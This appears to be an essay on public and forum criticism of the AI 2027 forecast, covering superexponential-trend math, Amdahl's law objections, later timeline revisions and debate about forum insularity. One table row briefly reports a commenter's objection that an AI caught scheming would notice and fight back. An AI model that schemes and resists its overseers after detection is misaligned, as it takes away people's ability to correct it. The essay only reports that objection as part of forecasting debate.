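AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* explains that the team's median was later than its most likely year partly because of possible shocks. Suppose a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance. A story about the most likely course of events would leave out all three. But if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, and any of them could delay progress.

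In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute praised the scenario and then listed many disagreements, including that China wouldn't clearly fall behind. Some Hacker News users had made nearly the same point as an accusation of prejudice. The AI Futures Project replied to Harms's list and, because many people doubted the forecast about China, began writing a post to defend it. The project evidently found more to answer in an objection stated as a forecasting error.

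The most technical objection reached the authors from Reddit. A user called Mambo-12345, who posts on LessWrong as Peter Johnson, attacked one of the forecast's two methods. It assumed that the length of task AI can complete might grow "superexponentially", with each doubling taking less time than the one before. With invented numbers, suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time. The number of months needed for $n$ doublings is

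$$5 + 5(0.9) + \dots + 5(0.9)^{n-1} = 50\,(1-0.9^{n})$$

Twenty doublings take 43.9 months and forty take 49.3, so a system that starts a million times weaker, and needs 20 extra doublings, reaches the same level only about five months later. Johnson joked that even a sloth with an abacus would reach AGI within a few years.

The authors conceded that they had built this part in a "quick-and-dirty way". They replied that the trend describes only recent AI systems, so nobody should apply it to a sloth, and that a second method had influenced them more. They also agreed to say more clearly how much the assumption mattered.

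Steve Newman, a blogger, wrote that the scenario was a bet against Amdahl's law, the rule that the slowest part of a process limits how much the whole can speed up. The scenario projected that AI would make research about 250 times faster. If 1% of the work still had to go at human speed, research could never go more than 100 times faster, and a 250-fold speedup would require that share to be 0.4% or less. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt answered that nothing would remain at human speed once AI was better than people at every part of research, but he thought a shortage of chips for experiments was a more serious limit.

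| Objection | Raised by | Answered by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The title is earlier than the authors' own median dates | Randaly, on LessWrong | Lifland | Title kept, though Kokotajlo later preferred "What Superintelligence Looks Like" |
| An AI that had been caught scheming would notice and fight back | Wei Dai, on LessWrong | Kokotajlo | He called it a good objection, but kept the story |
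| The superexponential trend swamps the starting point | Johnson, on Reddit and LessWrong | The authors | They promised a clearer explanation |
| Chip production and networks limit growth | Hacker News user | Another user, linking to the research | No change |
| China wouldn't fall behind | Harms, and Hacker News users | The authors, and other users | The authors prepared a defense |

Some months later a physicist published a much longer critique of the forecasting model on several sites and reported that one of the forecasters had promised several changes to the write-up. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the criticisms excellent but thought the physicist was holding a forecast to the standards of a physics model. That is a fair defense of using a rough model, though readers also need to know how rough it is.

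The dispute about superexponential growth continued. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead listed it among the "huge weaknesses" of their main method. By then they were also forecasting from companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up programmers. Several critics had raised the issue, so the change can't be credited to Johnson alone.

### The November 2026 update

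The Hacker News readers who found the scenario too fast were partly right about its first year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Kokotajlo had also moved his own dates later. In April 2026, however, he moved his median date for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The date marks when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI programmers.

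In November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this acceleration five months ahead of the original scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the fastest, had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

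All the authors now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. A company would choose such a system over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The authors published quickly, admitted they might have made modeling errors, asked for corrections, and listed possible reasons their model had been wrong.

Mowshowitz agreed in *Quickly, There's No Time* that forecasts should move earlier, but put the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thought people had waited too long to change their minds, since the companies had been describing the speed-up for months.

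In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argued that METR's benchmark and *AI 2027* overstated the length of tasks AI can complete. OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own staff's work showed AI completing much shorter tasks than either implied. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than either had predicted. Naam attributed the gap to benchmarks favoring well-defined tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong.

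Naam relied on data from OpenAI and Google, and the forecasters relied most on METR's report about Anthropic. Both could be right if the companies differ. Outsiders can't compare the companies properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report.

### Are the researcher forums insular?

Hacker News users complained that the scenario came from a closed world of foundations that vouch for each other. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the field more gently, as a small world with contested premises. As an example, it notes that Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, whose alarming forecasts it quotes, are married. When people this closely connected warn of the same danger, their warnings aren't independent.

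LessWrong's 2023 survey supports part of the charge. Of the 558 respondents, 75% were cisgender men, 79% were non-Hispanic white, and almost half lived in the United States. These figures cover only people who chose to answer. Nobody has comparable figures for people who post about AI on Reddit, so the survey can't show that LessWrong is less varied than Reddit.

The objections to *AI 2027* are better evidence. Harms disagreed with its claims about China, company secrecy and humanoid robots, but praised its emphasis on AI that improves itself, the premise outsiders most often doubt. Newman and several Hacker News users questioned that premise. Still, the harshest technical criticism appeared on LessWrong too, and its authors replied there, so the forum didn't suppress disagreement. LessWrong members tend to argue about how fast AI would improve itself more often than about whether it would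 start to.

General forums have sometimes been right first. Reddit users and r/accelerate's moderators were describing chatbot delusions in spring 2025, while Adele Lopez's investigation appeared on LessWrong that September. LessWrong's moderators had seen similar writers for months, but a moderator who reads one strange essay learns less about its writer than a relative who lives with them.

In the April 2025 thread, a Hacker News user made the same argument about biological weapons and laboratory work that areoform made in 2026. The trial areoform cited supported that argument in the case of novices. By contrast, people who wrote "AGI 2027" beside their names years ago deserve little credit even if the new forecast comes true, unless they said what they meant by AGI.

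### Traffic between the forums

Arguments often move between these sites. The LessWrong post *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* copied an outside blogger's criticism and inserted replies between the paragraphs, and the blogger came to argue back. A Hacker News user linked to a post on r/singularity to try to prove that AI could already make 3D models. Some of this sharing is hostile. In *Came across this fuckin disaster on Ye Olde LinkedIn*, a thread on a network similar to Reddit, the poster reproduced a glowing review of *AI 2027* and inserted laughter after the authors' names.

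Some subreddits partly resemble LessWrong. In *ML Scaling Subreddit*, Gwern Branwen, a longtime LessWrong contributor, describes r/mlscaling as a place for research on very large models, which, like particle physics, needs large investments and special methods. The subreddit also covers who will pay for the models and how they will affect the world. r/slatestarcodex is for readers of Scott Alexander's blogs. Many of its members know LessWrong's vocabulary, but unlike on LessWrong, every vote counts equally.

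Because people belong to several forums, a view can look more widespread than it is. For example, Johnson's criticism appeared on both Reddit and LessWrong. In the Hacker News thread, a user who worked with AI models every day agreed with Alexander. Another replied that this user was biased because they were a fan of Alexander's blog, then admitted to the same bias.
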